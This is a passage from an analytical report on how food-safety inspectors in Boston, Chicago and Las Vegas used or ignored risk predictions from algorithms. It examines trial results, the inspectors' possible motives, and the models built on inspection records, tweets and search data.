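By this calculation, the prediction gain was about 5.1 weighted violations per visit (13.0 − 7.9) and the decision gain was about 1.3 (9.2 − 7.9). Inspectors therefore achieved roughly a quarter of the prediction gain. The dockets could have raised the yield by only 2.4, and inspectors achieved a little over half of that. "Erased" is too strong a word for either result, though much of the possible gain was lost.

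Even the quarter is uncertain. The trial had no group of inspectors working without dockets, so nobody knows what inspectors would have done in those two months without them. According to the 2022 version, they did not usually plan their work in advance and changed their route during the day. They might have visited some of the 78 restaurants anyway, in which case the dockets had less effect. The figure of 7.9 also comes only from restaurants that inspectors visited. If they skipped many places that both they and an algorithm had chosen, the figure for their full lists would be higher and the decision gain smaller. If the algorithms' choices that inspectors skipped were cleaner than those they visited, the prediction gain was smaller too, so inspectors kept a larger share of it.

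### What the city did afterwards

Boston kept using predictions after the trial. Inspectors had a new model from June 2016, and the City of Boston credited it with a rise in inspections that found critical violations. DrivenData, which had run the original contest, reported that the city was finding around 60% of the most critical violations earlier than before. Neither source reports how often inspectors followed the new model's recommendations, so it is unclear from these figures whether adherence improved.

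There is some evidence that inspectors looked at the lists. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Finding the Rat*, an article from a Harvard programme on city government, describes how Michelle Tat, Boston's chief data scientist, and her team sent out an automated spreadsheet each week listing the restaurants most likely to have violations. The list was at first meant to inform inspectors, not direct them. Tat's team was not sure that anyone used it until the system broke down and inspectors sent a flurry of requests asking why it had not updated. The requests show that some inspectors had come to expect the list, but not that they visited the restaurants at the top of it, and the team had no routine way to find out. During the trial, the researchers could compare each inspector's plans with the docket and with her visits, but the weekly spreadsheet did not allow that comparison because it came with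 no record of her plans.

Glaeser and colleagues report that the city explored targeting for a few years and then returned to its old system, which set priorities using only the number of inspections each restaurant was due and complaints from the public. They do not give a date or a reason. Their account is consistent with the City of Boston's *Health Division* web page, which says that how often inspectors visit depends on the type of establishment, and that they also respond to complaints and check that owners have corrected earlier violations. The page does not mention a risk ranking.

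Other cities have also given up on elaborate models. Seven of the 29 departments interviewed for the 2022 version used some kind of data-driven algorithm to guide inspections, and all that had tried a more sophisticated one had since replaced it with something simpler. Boston stopped ranking restaurants by risk altogether. It could have kept using a plain average of past violations at almost no cost, and that average had done about as well as the random forest in the city's own trial.

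## Why Boston's inspectors passed over recommended restaurants

After the trial, city staff asked the inspectors why they had not followed the dockets. The inspectors gave many reasons, most often that the list did not account for distance. They said they had tried to visit the closest restaurants while giving priority to those they thought most likely to have violations.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Glaeser and colleagues checked this explanation and several others against the trial's records. Some would make the skipped visits a sensible trade for the city, while others, such as inspectors' mistaken beliefs about which restaurants are dirty, would mean the city gained nothing from skipping them.

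### Distance

Inspectors often skipped a restaurant that was closer than the one they went to next, so distance does not explain those choices. Glaeser and colleagues found this by comparing the distance inspectors travelled to their next restaurant with the distance to the nearest algorithm-ranked restaurant on the docket that they did not inspect.

This rules out the simplest version of the inspectors' explanation, that they just drove to the nearest restaurant on the list. But it is a weak test of whether distance mattered at all, because it compares the restaurant they chose with the closest of the many they skipped. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an inspector skips 15 recommended restaurants, scattered around her ward in the same way as the one she visits next. If she ignored distance, the nearest of the 15 would be closer than the one she chose 15 times out of 16. If she gave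 distance some weight, that would happen less often, but it could still happen on most trips.

The distance of a single trip also doesn't show how well a restaurant fits into a day's route. An inspector might drive past a recommended restaurant because the next one on her own list is beside three others she plans to visit. A stronger test would check whether inspectors still preferred their own choices when the restaurants were equally far away. Still, the evidence shows that inspectors could often have visited a recommended restaurant without a long detour, so distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

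### Overdue visits, severity and popularity

Inspectors might also have been catching up on overdue visits, or going where violations would be more serious or affect more customers. The table gives averages for restaurants that only one method ranked in its top 20, then for restaurants that inspectors visited and those they skipped.

| Feature | Inspectors only | Data-rich only | Data-poor only | Visited | Skipped |
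|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days since last inspection | 181 | 153 | 165 | 181 | 172 |
| Level III violations | 1.12 | 1.45 | 1.54 | – | – |
| Number of Yelp reviews | 154 | 120 | 144 | 141 | 158 |
| Age in years | 7.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Chain restaurants | 10% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Seafood restaurants | 6% | 0% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| Yelp price level (1 is cheapest) | 1.27 | 1.40 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.31 |

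The restaurants on the inspectors' lists had waited a little longer for a visit than those on the algorithms' lists, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The gap between visited and skipped restaurants was only 8 days, with a margin of error of about 22 days. Inspectors may have slightly favoured overdue restaurants, but the trial provides little evidence that they did. Because the department wanted two visits a year, the number of restaurants that had waited more than six months would be more informative than the average wait.

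There is no sign that inspectors gave up some minor violations to find more serious ones. The restaurants on their lists had fewer Level III violations, the most serious kind, than those on the algorithms' lists. These violations accounted for about 52% of the weighted score in all three groups, so the inspectors' lists were not tilted towards severe problems either. (The averages imply higher scores than inspectors found during the trial, so they probably cover other inspections too.)

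A dirty kitchen can make more people ill if it serves more customers. Glaeser and colleagues used the number of Yelp reviews to measure popularity. Restaurants on the inspectors' lists had more reviews than those on the algorithms' lists, but the restaurants inspectors visited had fewer than those they skipped. Neither difference was statistically significant. Review counts are also only a rough guide to how many people eat at a restaurant, because some restaurants' customers are more likely to write reviews than other restaurants' customers.

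Officials may depart from risk scores because they have other goals. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, describes Stevenson and Doleac's research on Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high scores. No pattern this clear appears in Boston, though the researchers did not test every goal an inspector might have had. In the 2019 version, Glaeser and colleagues mention fairness as one possibility. Both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and some inspection departments are sensitive about such targeting.

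### Rules of thumb

People involved in the trial told the researchers that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones. An inspector who relied on these associations would put such restaurants on her own list and might pass over a recommended restaurant that did not fit them.

The clearest evidence is that the restaurants on the inspectors' lists were older. They had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for those on the data-rich algorithm's list and 3.2 for those on the data-poor algorithm's. Chains were also more common on the inspectors' lists, but they made up only 10% of those lists and seafood restaurants 6%, so at least 84% of the restaurants were neither. The inspectors' choices were cheaper than the data-rich algorithm's but slightly more expensive than the data-poor algorithm's, which is weak evidence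 that they followed a rule about price.

Inspectors may have listed older restaurants because they knew them better. Someone asked to name 18 places to inspect will probably think first of those she has walked past for a year. The trial can't distinguish this effect of familiarity from a belief that older restaurants are dirtier.

The rules also explain inspectors' own lists better than they explain which restaurants inspectors skipped. Visited restaurants were slightly older than skipped ones, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Visited restaurants were also slightly less likely to serve mainly seafood, and less likely to take reservations or offer table service, which fits a preference for cheaper places. But most of them came from the inspectors' own lists, so these averages are weak evidence of how inspectors chose among the algorithms' suggestions. Comparing the ages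 and prices of the suggestions inspectors accepted with those they rejected would be more useful.

Glaeser and colleagues still find this explanation the most plausible, though they call the evidence only suggestive. They compare it with a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in which managers who appeared to overrule job-test results ended up with worse hires. If Boston's inspectors relied on rules of thumb that predicted violations poorly, that would explain why the restaurants on their lists had fewer violations and why the inspectors thought they were doing the right thing.

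### Algorithm aversion

Most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from laboratory experiments. Glaeser and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people preferred their own forecasts after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, even when the algorithm was more accurate overall. Glaeser and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave statistical forecasts too little weight even after learning that their own were far less accurate.

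*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and artificial intelligence, reports a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice. That figure alone does not prove aversion to algorithms, because participants may have already agreed with the advice. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people combined their own judgement with an algorithm's, relying on the algorithm too much when their own insights were more valuable and too little when the algorithm was better.

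A strong dislike of algorithms seems unlikely to explain why Boston's inspectors passed over recommended restaurants. The department had not told them that an algorithm chose the added restaurants, though they might have guessed that a computer was involved, and they reportedly liked the idea of using data. In 2019, Glaeser and colleagues listed algorithm aversion as a possible cause, along with differing objectives and strong prior beliefs. By 2022, they considered algorithm aversion a less likely explanation than rules of thumb.

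Inspectors also had little chance to see the algorithms fail. During the trial, each made only about four visits to restaurants that the algorithms had ranked in their top 20 but the inspectors had not. They found more violations than usual on those visits, which should have increased their confidence in the list. If inspectors had developed an aversion to the algorithms through experience, they would have become less willing to visit these restaurants over the four periods, especially after finding a clean kitchen at one. That change would have been hard to detect with so few visits per inspector.

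Even with the algorithm concealed, inspectors could have been reluctant to take advice from any source. Glaeser and colleagues cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who suggest that apparent aversion to algorithms may partly be a preference for one's own opinion over anyone else's. An inspector could recognise the names she had not chosen, and passing over them for that reason would produce the pattern seen in Boston. The trial could not test for this because the docket never included suggestions from another person, such as a senior colleague.

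### Ties to owners

Glaeser and colleagues think Boston's inspectors were unlikely to have passed over many recommended restaurants because they were friendly with the owners. Inspectors visited infrequently and changed wards every two years, so they had little chance to get to know owners. They also tended to choose older businesses, even though those owners had had more time to build relationships with inspectors.

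Familiarity may affect inspections sooner than this reasoning assumes. Jin and Lee studied Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010 in *A Tale of Repetition* (2014). Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7–17.5% more violations than inspectors making their second visit. Repeat inspectors may have been more lenient, or new inspectors may have noticed violations that repeat inspectors had stopped seeing. Either way, the effect appeared by the second visit, so rotating inspectors every two years would not prevent it.

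But Jin and Lee measured what inspectors reported after they arrived, while the question in Boston is which restaurants they visited. Inspectors skipped 272 of the restaurants that an algorithm ranked in its top 20, or about 15 each. Friendships might explain a few of these omissions, but an inspector would need a great many friendships to explain them all.

### Incentives and overfull dockets

The department asked inspectors to work down the docket from the top, but the published accounts mention no reward for following this order or penalty for ignoring it. Visiting dirty restaurants first could spare inspectors complaint visits and help their careers, but finding violations also created work. According to the 2019 version, the city had to reinspect a restaurant within 30 days if an inspector found critical violations. An inspector with a full schedule might therefore have put off visiting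 a restaurant where she expected to find them.

The workload explanation is speculative, since Glaeser and colleagues did not test it. It predicts that inspectors would choose cleaner restaurants, and they did, but inspectors who were bad at spotting dirty ones would have done the same. Comparing inspectors with heavier and lighter workloads might distinguish the two explanations, because only the first depends on how busy inspectors were.

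The dockets were so long that inspectors could easily ignore the added names. At about five visits per period, an inspector who had ranked 18 restaurants could fill more than three periods with her own choices. The length of the dockets explains why inspectors had to choose and how they could choose only familiar places, but not why they favoured their own choices instead of working down the list.

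A Swiss experiment shows how incentives can affect how officials use a prediction, even when they believe it. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) studied 86 caseworkers at public employment offices in the canton of Fribourg between October 2013 and February 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each of 3,183 job seekers would be out of work, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half. The agency wanted caseworkers to concentrate on people at risk of long unemployment.

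The caseworkers adjusted their expectations in response to the predictions, but they gave more attention to people who were likely to find work quickly, and were more likely to schedule a second meeting with them within a month. These job seekers then left unemployment sooner. Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers were protecting their reputations. A supervisor may blame the caseworker if the algorithm predicts a short spell of unemployment and the person stays unemployed for longer, whereas a prediction of a long spell gives the caseworker an excuse. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment varied only whether caseworkers saw a prediction, not how their supervisors judged them.

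Boston recorded where inspectors went but did not ask whether they believed the recommendations. An inspector who skipped a recommended restaurant may have doubted that it was dirty, or may have agreed with the list but had another reason to go elsewhere.

### Why the researchers could not settle the question

Glaeser and colleagues write that their analysis "cannot fully pin down the mechanism". They had anonymised rankings and inspection results, but no record of inspectors' reasons at the time of each choice. The reasons inspectors gave afterwards may have been honest but incomplete. People who have just gone against their instructions are also likely to prefer an explanation that sounds responsible.

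Several of the explanations also predict the same behaviour. Suppose an inspector visits an old, cheap restaurant from her own list and skips a newer one that an algorithm recommended. She may believe that old restaurants are dirtier, know the neighbourhood better, be avoiding a detour or dislike being told where to go. To separate these explanations, the city would have had to vary one thing at a time, for instance by telling only half the inspectors that an algorithm had chosen the restaurants, or by grouping recommendations by street for only half of them. Instead, all the inspectors worked under much the same conditions.

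Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues changed their summary of the inspectors' motives over time. In the abstract of the January 2022 version, they wrote that inspectors had overridden the recommendations "without improving decisions based on other organizational objectives". In an October 2022 abstract, they wrote that inspectors had done so partly in consideration of such objectives. In the final article's abstract, they conclude that inspectors acted partly to consider other objectives, but without improving outcomes.

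These statements are compatible, because an inspector can try to reduce her driving and fail. The number of departments interviewed had risen from 29 to 55 by October 2022, the clearest change in the evidence. No new data from the trial appear in the abstracts, and the inspectors' own explanation, that they were trying to limit travel, was already in the January version. The extra interviews make it more believable that inspectors care about distance and other goals, but people in other cities cannot know what Boston's inspectors were thinking in 2016. INSEAD (2024), the business school where one of the researchers works, wrote more cautiously in its summary of the final article that managers "perhaps" have wider objectives to consider.

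The conclusion about outcomes is also tentative. The trial found no clear improvement in travel, overdue visits, severity or popularity, but the travel test was weak and the other comparisons were too imprecise to rule out small gains. The results suggest that inspectors missed violations they could have found, without any demonstrated benefit to the city, although there may have been a benefit that the trial did not detect.

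### What other food departments told the researchers

To find out whether Boston was unusual, Glaeser and colleagues contacted inspection departments in the 100 largest US cities. The 2022 version of their paper reports interviews of up to an hour with 29 departments, covering 37 cities. All 29, including those that had used algorithms, let inspectors make the final choice of where to inspect. More than 70% rated the importance of inspectors' discretion at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. The 55 departments in the final article also gave their inspectors considerable authority over decisions.

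The most common reason was that inspectors know the restaurants. One manager explained that they know which places tend to do well in inspections and which do poorly. But an average of past violations captures this kind of knowledge, and in Boston, choosing restaurants by that average turned up dirtier ones than the inspectors' own choices did. Another manager gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier as the season approaches and may fall behind on hygiene. This knowledge is valuable and an algorithm might well miss it, but a city could add some of it to the data, such as the stadium's location and the dates of the games.

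Managers also wanted inspectors to balance several goals. They mentioned travel most often, and one argued that inspectors should choose restaurants with many violations within a single area. Another compared a small restaurant that sells 400 hamburgers a day with a fast-food branch that sells 4,000. Food at the small restaurant may sit out for much longer, so this manager considered temperature problems there more serious. A manager who cared most about the number of customers at risk might send the inspector to the busier place instead, so the two would want different rankings.

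Two departments favored letting inspectors plan their own work because they thought it made inspectors happier in their jobs and less likely to burn out. If so, this discretion could benefit a department even when it reduces the number of violations found.

Inspectors elsewhere also made limited use of algorithmic advice, even when they did not dislike it. In the department where 39% of the 36 inspectors never used the recommendations, a survey found that only 6% considered them not useful, while 44% were neutral, 35% found them useful and 12% found them extremely useful. Most of those who used the recommendations looked at them monthly, quarterly or when they moved to a new district, in the last case perhaps because they wanted advice mainly when they didn't know the area. The department reported that one of its earlier algorithms, based on Twitter data, had been 64% more effective than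 inspectors, so its inspectors were probably missing violations by consulting the recommendations so rarely.

Most departments without an algorithm believed they needed more data or technical skill before they could use one, even though they all had records of past inspections and Boston's data-poor algorithm required nothing else.

### Accepting advice that confirms one's own view

Listening to officials as they decide can reveal more about why they decline advice. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado. Small teams discussed reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. Some teams then saw a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. They were supposed to consider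 it before making a final decision.

The recordings covered 207 reports. Caseworkers accepted scores that agreed with their team's view, and the researchers never heard them question one. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range as uninformative. When a score contradicted them, they usually looked for faults in the tool. They argued that it relied too much on a family's history, put too much weight on factors such as alcohol, or lacked details that were in the new report. In one case, a team decided not to investigate despite a score of 19, reasoning that the concerns were in the past.

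Some of these objections were reasonable, because the tool did not use information from the new report. But the caseworkers raised them only when they disagreed with the score, so they did not scrutinize all scores equally. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. They did not find that caseworkers opposed algorithms on principle, and the caseworkers generally seemed willing to look at the scores. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

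In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen report a similar pattern from an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers chose where to go to intercept fleeing suspects in imaginary cases, and a mock AI system recommended a location that either matched or contradicted what they would normally expect. The officers trusted the matching recommendations more, by roughly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted. Adding a short explanation made no statistically significant difference.

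In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested 1,345 civil servants for a related kind of selectivity and did not find that they followed algorithmic advice more readily when it fit a stereotype. The experiment took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such discrimination.

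Boston's results fit the pattern seen in Douglas County, where officials also formed their own view before they saw the advice. Boston's inspectors were about twice as likely to visit a restaurant if it came from their own list. Writing down a list may have made them more committed to it. Glaeser and colleagues doubt this, because inspectors did not usually plan their work in advance and knew that the city would add other restaurants. The trial could not show how inspectors would have responded if they had received the docket before making their own lists.

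The docket listed restaurants without risk scores, so inspectors also had no reason to change their minds. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, found a similar problem in Pennsylvania, where most of the judges she interviewed ignored a tool meant to help with sentencing. After years of public criticism, the state had changed the tool so that judges saw only "NA" or a note suggesting that they seek additional information. Even judges who supported risk assessment in general criticized this tool. Pruss attributes its failure to the state's changes, poor communication with judges and differences in local practice, rather than to a general distrust of algorithms.

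Officials may not follow a tool more as they spend more time with it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions at a child-protection agency in the western United States, where software could display risk scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, the scores had a modest effect on decisions about low-risk cases and none on higher-risk ones, and the effect weakened after the first few months. If Boston's inspectors had behaved like these caseworkers, extending their eight-week trial would not have raised adherence.

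## Chicago and Las Vegas: food inspections scheduled with a model

In Chicago and Las Vegas, managers received the predictions and told inspectors where to go, so inspectors could not skip a recommended restaurant as easily as inspectors in Boston could. Both cities reported that the predictions helped, but Chicago's best-known figure comes from a simulation, and neither city measured how closely its staff followed the rankings.

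### Chicago's model

When Chicago began work on its model in 2014, it had more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors. The Department of Public Health had to inspect most of these places twice a year. About 15% of its inspections found a critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard such as food kept at an unsafe temperature.

City data scientists built the model with volunteers from the insurer Allstate. McBride, Aavik and colleagues interviewed six people connected with the project for *Co-creating an Open Government Data Driven Public Service*. The head of the health department hesitated at first, but agreed to a test because she had heard about the city's earlier success in predicting rodent outbreaks. The first version of the model was wrong because of a misunderstanding about one variable, and the team had to correct it.

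The finished model is a logistic regression. It estimates p, the probability that a routine inspection will find at least one critical violation, from this equation:

**log( p / (1 − p) ) = constant + Σ (coefficient × feature)**

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a violation, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Increasing a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by e raised to the power of its coefficient. The team estimated the coefficients from 17,075 inspections between September 2011 and April 2014. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, list all 16 features, including these:

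| Feature | Coefficient | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector from the group that cites most often | 1.555 | × 4.7 |
| Inspector from the group that cites least often | −1.306 | × 0.27 |
| Critical violation at the last inspection | 0.427 | × 1.5 |
| Licence to serve alcohol | 0.411 | × 1.5 |
| Serious (less than critical) violation at the last inspection | 0.302 | × 1.4 |
| Licence to sell tobacco | 0.171 | × 1.2 |
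| Each year since the last inspection | 0.097 | × 1.1 |
| Business licence more than four years old | −0.164 | × 0.85 |

The other features are four more groups of inspectors, the day's high temperature, and nearby burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for new garbage carts. The city grouped its inspectors to protect their identities and named the groups after colours. The purple group cited critical violations most often and the brown group least often.

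### Who turned the scores into visits

Chicago's Director of Food Protection made the schedules. According to Kannan and colleagues, she considered the risk scores alongside other expert knowledge and practical constraints, and inspectors did not see the scores. Thompson reports in *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media* (PBS, February 2016) that she assigned inspectors to restaurants they had to visit, starting with the highest scores. She therefore had the power to override the model.

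Chicago also kept its older risk categories. It was using the model's predictions to set priorities among the establishments it already considered highest-risk, according to *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (City of Chicago, 2015).

Inspectors lost little choice when Chicago introduced the model, because a manager had already been assigning their visits. Braverman (2016), in *Chicago leads in predicting food safety violations*, quotes a CityLab article in which a health official says the introduction went smoothly because the department had deliberately changed its existing practices as little as possible.

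These accounts show who had formal authority, but not how often the director departed from the ranking, how many assigned visits inspectors carried out, or whether inspectors could rearrange their day. Inspectors also kept some discretion once they arrived, since they could help an owner fix a problem instead of citing it.

### The claim of seven days

Chicago tested the model on inspections it had already completed. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in the usual order and found critical violations at 258. Analysts then reordered the same visits by predicted risk, keeping the number of visits each day the same, and calculated when inspectors would have found each violation.

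The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* reports that inspectors found 141 of the 258 establishments with critical violations (55%) in the first half of the period. With the reordered schedule, they would have found 178 (69%) in that half. They would have found critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average, but the standard deviation was 25 days, and they would have found some violations later than they did.

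Thompson describes this as a 25% increase in the rate of finding violations. The increase applies only to the first half, where 178 is about 26% more than 141. The total stayed at 258 because the simulation used the same inspections. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* explains that the city expected to find violations sooner, without finding more of them.

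A perfect ranking would have put all 258 establishments first. If visits and violations were spread evenly within each half of the two months, that would have brought the average discovery forward by about 24 days, so the model achieved a little under a third of that improvement. The usual order was not much better than chance. It put 141 of the 258 in the first half, while a random order would have put about 129 there, and the difference could easily be luck.

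The simulation also assumes that a kitchen with a violation in October would have had the same violation in September. Kannan and colleagues doubt this for the two most common critical violations, which concern food temperature and the equipment for storing food. They studied 8,783 inspections of the 51 most common restaurant chains and found more of these violations in warmer months. An inspector who arrives earlier might find a refrigerator that has not yet failed.

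### How much depended on the inspector

The strongest predictor in the model was the inspector's group. In the training data, inspectors in the purple group cited a critical violation in 40.6% of visits, and those in the brown group in 2.4%. Switching a restaurant from a brown inspector to a purple one multiplies its predicted odds of a critical violation by about 17, while having had both a critical and a serious violation at the last inspection only doubles them.

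As a result, the model moved restaurants connected with purple inspectors to the front. Kannan and colleagues found that it put all 99 purple-group restaurants in the two-month test among the first 234 visits. Inspectors cited 43 of the 99 for critical violations. If the usual order had spread these 43 over the two months like the other violations, about 23 would have fallen in the first half. Moving all of them there adds about 20, more than half of the model's 37 extra early discoveries.

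The published accounts disagree about which inspector's group the model used. Kannan and colleagues say it used the group of the inspector who last visited the restaurant. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, say it used the group of the inspector conducting the inspection being predicted, and the city's own list of predictors includes "inspector assigned". If Singh and colleagues are right, the model was partly predicting which inspector was likely to write a citation. They attribute the gap between groups mainly to the inspectors, not the restaurants, so part of the seven-day gain may not reflect dirtier kitchens.

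The simulated schedule might also have been impossible to carry out. At an even pace, 234 visits would take about nine days. If purple inspectors had to make their own 99 visits, they would have to do two months of routine work in those nine days and would then have no routine work left. Giving some of the visits to other inspectors might change the results. Singh and colleagues conclude that gains from a schedule that ignores such limits may be illusory.

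A more practical version sorted visits only within each group of inspectors, so each group kept its usual number of visits per day. Over 16 test periods of 60 days each, inspectors would have found critical violations sooner with this version than in the actual order, though later than with the original model. The ranking therefore retained some value without the advantage of sending the strictest inspectors first. The new version was also fairer across the city. Under the original model, two of Chicago's nine regions would have waited at least ten days longer than average for inspectors to find their critical violations.

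Kannan and colleagues recommended that the city stop using inspector groups as a predictor, because a restaurant cannot control who inspects it. A director who followed the scores would have sent inspectors to a restaurant with a clean record before one with recent violations if their inspectors came from different groups. Overriding the ranking in such cases could have been sensible.

### Whether the gain held up in operation

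Chicago began using the model in early 2015. Kannan and colleagues tested whether it helped by comparing monthly hit rates before and after January 2015. They used records of 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 inspections prompted by complaints, from January 2010 to June 2018.

Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if the model was catching problems earlier, the hit rate should stay the same or rise for routine inspections and stay the same or fall for complaint inspections. Instead, both rose. For routine inspections, the hit rate rose for five kinds of critical violation and fell for one. Stricter inspectors or a changing mix of restaurants could explain this pattern, and city staff told the researchers that changes the staff had made after feedback from the state could also explain it. The researchers conclude that it is unclear whether the model led to earlier discoveries.

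This test could not have shown whether the model succeeded or failed, so the simulated gain remains unconfirmed. If inspectors visit every restaurant, a better order changes when they find violations but may not change the hit rate. The hit rate can also rise because inspectors have become stricter, which would affect both routine and complaint inspections.

The director told Thompson that inspectors were now finding more critical and serious violations in the first quarter of the year. An effective ranking would produce this result, and warm weather cannot explain it. But she gave no figures, and stricter inspections could also have caused the increase.

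The order of visits mattered more in practice than in the simulation, because Chicago did not reach every restaurant. A November 2016 audit by the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found that in 2015 only 3,566 high-risk establishments, or 43.9%, received both of their required visits. A restaurant near the bottom of the ranking might have missed a visit altogether, so the benefit of a good ranking, or the harm from a bad one, could exceed seven days.

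### Las Vegas: finding food poisoning in tweets

The Southern Nevada Health District, which covers Las Vegas, used real inspections to test predictions from a system called nEmesis. The system searched Twitter for people who seemed to have food poisoning and worked out where they had eaten. *Deploying nEmesis* (Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked.

The system collected tweets that carried the sender's location and matched each one sent within 50 metres of a food venue to the nearest venue. It then tracked the sender's tweets for the next five days, even if they left the city, because most restaurant customers in Las Vegas are tourists. If someone tweeted from several restaurants before falling ill, the system counted the illness against all of them and used other customers' tweets to identify the likely source.

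A language model gave each tweet a score by adding up weights for its words and phrases. "Stomach" added 1.76 and "threw up" added 0.63, while "sick of being" subtracted 0.60. The researchers had trained the model on 8,000 tweets, each labelled by five people. The system treated tweets that scored above 1 as signs of food poisoning and ranked venues by the number of these tweets. When the researchers tested the model on 10,000 other tweets, it detected 96% of those that indicated illness, and 75% of the tweets it flagged did indicate illness.

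On a typical day, about 600 people tweeted from food venues, and the system found around 12 new tweets that strongly suggested food poisoning. Even one ill customer could therefore move a restaurant up the list.

The trial ran from January to March 2015. A manager checked the list every day and chose which restaurants on it to inspect. For each one, the district picked a control restaurant similar in location, size, cuisine and permit type. The inspector had to give both a standard inspection and did not know which was the control, so could not look harder at the restaurant from the list, as Boston's inspectors could.

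Inspectors found an average of 9 demerits at the restaurants from the list and 6 at the controls (p = 0.019). A critical violation counts for 5 demerits and a major one for 3, so the difference is equivalent to one major violation per visit. Sadilek and colleagues report 142 inspections in total, while slides from the Southern Nevada Health District (2016) list 72 in each group, or 144.

The researchers instead emphasise that eleven restaurants from the list received a grade of C or worse, compared with seven controls, which they call a 64% improvement. The increase is actually 57%, and with about 71 restaurants in each group, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. They also estimate that the system could prevent more than 9,000 cases of food poisoning a year, but this assumes that each of the four extra restaurants would otherwise have caused an average outbreak of about 18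 cases. The difference in demerits is much better evidence that the tweets were useful.

The comparison still does not measure the gain from better prediction, because the controls were chosen for their similarity to the listed restaurants, and inspectors might otherwise have gone elsewhere. The manager's selection also affects the result. If she recognised the most worrying tweets, the restaurants she passed over may have been cleaner than the ones she chose, and the trial has no results for them.

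### The trial with Google searches

Both cities later tested FINDER, which used Google searches instead of tweets. It drew on anonymised data from people who had agreed to share their location with Google (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018, *Machine-learned epidemiology*). For each restaurant, it estimated the share of visitors who searched for symptoms of food poisoning within three days of their visit. Customers did not have to post anything from the restaurant, so FINDER covered many more people than nEmesis had.

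The trial ran in Las Vegas from May to August 2016 and in Chicago from November 2016 to March 2017. Each morning, the health departments received a list of suspect restaurants and sent inspectors to them. The inspectors did not know whether a visit had come from the list. The researchers counted a restaurant as unsafe if its grade reflected a serious violation.

| Reason for the inspection | Inspections | Share unsafe |
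|---|---|---|
| FINDER, both cities | 132 | 52.3% |
| All other inspections, both cities | 10,786 | 24.7% |
| Routine inspections, both cities | 9,495 | 22.7% |
| FINDER, Chicago only | 71 | 52.1% |
| Complaints, Chicago only | 1,291 | 39.4% |

The paper's summary describes the restaurants FINDER flagged as 3.1 times as likely to be unsafe as the others, but that figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for city and restaurant type. The share of unsafe restaurants was 2.1 times as high. FINDER also did better than complaints in Chicago, perhaps because people tend to blame the last place they ate. In 38% of the cases that FINDER linked to a restaurant, the likely source was a restaurant the person had visited before the last one.

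The researchers did not pair FINDER's restaurants with controls, so other differences between the groups could account for some of the gap. The comparison with routine inspections also provides little evidence about whether FINDER was better than Chicago's own model. Kannan and colleagues point out that Chicago's model had to schedule every restaurant, which lowers its hit rate, while FINDER had to identify only a few. A fairer test would have compared FINDER's 71 Chicago restaurants with the 71 that the city's model ranked highest. Sadilek and colleagues recommend using FINDER to supplement existing inspections, not replace them.

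### What the two cities show about adherence

The Las Vegas and Google trials show that a department can get inspectors to visit recommended restaurants by assigning the visits. But these assignments took up very little of the inspectors' time. FINDER accounted for about 1.2% of inspections in each city during its trial. The health departments had limited the number of suggested visits, so the researchers sent only the strongest cases. Boston's inspectors, by contrast, received dockets with far more restaurants than they could visit. Inspectors who accept an occasional assignment might still resist having a model plan their whole week.

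Chicago's model covered most routine work, but inspectors there never chose freely from its ranking. Managers assigned visits both before and after the city adopted the model, so comparing the two periods cannot show what happens when a department takes the choice away from inspectors. Unlike Boston, Chicago did not ask inspectors where they would have gone, so the city's experience cannot show whether they had private information that the schedule did not use.

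Comparing Chicago or Las Vegas with Boston does not isolate the effect of who chose the visits, because the cities also differed in their models, rules and staff. A city could test that effect by giving every inspector a ranking from the same model and requiring a randomly selected group to follow it. If both groups recorded violations in the same way, the difference in violations found would show whether discretion helped or hurt.

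### Whether the programmes still run

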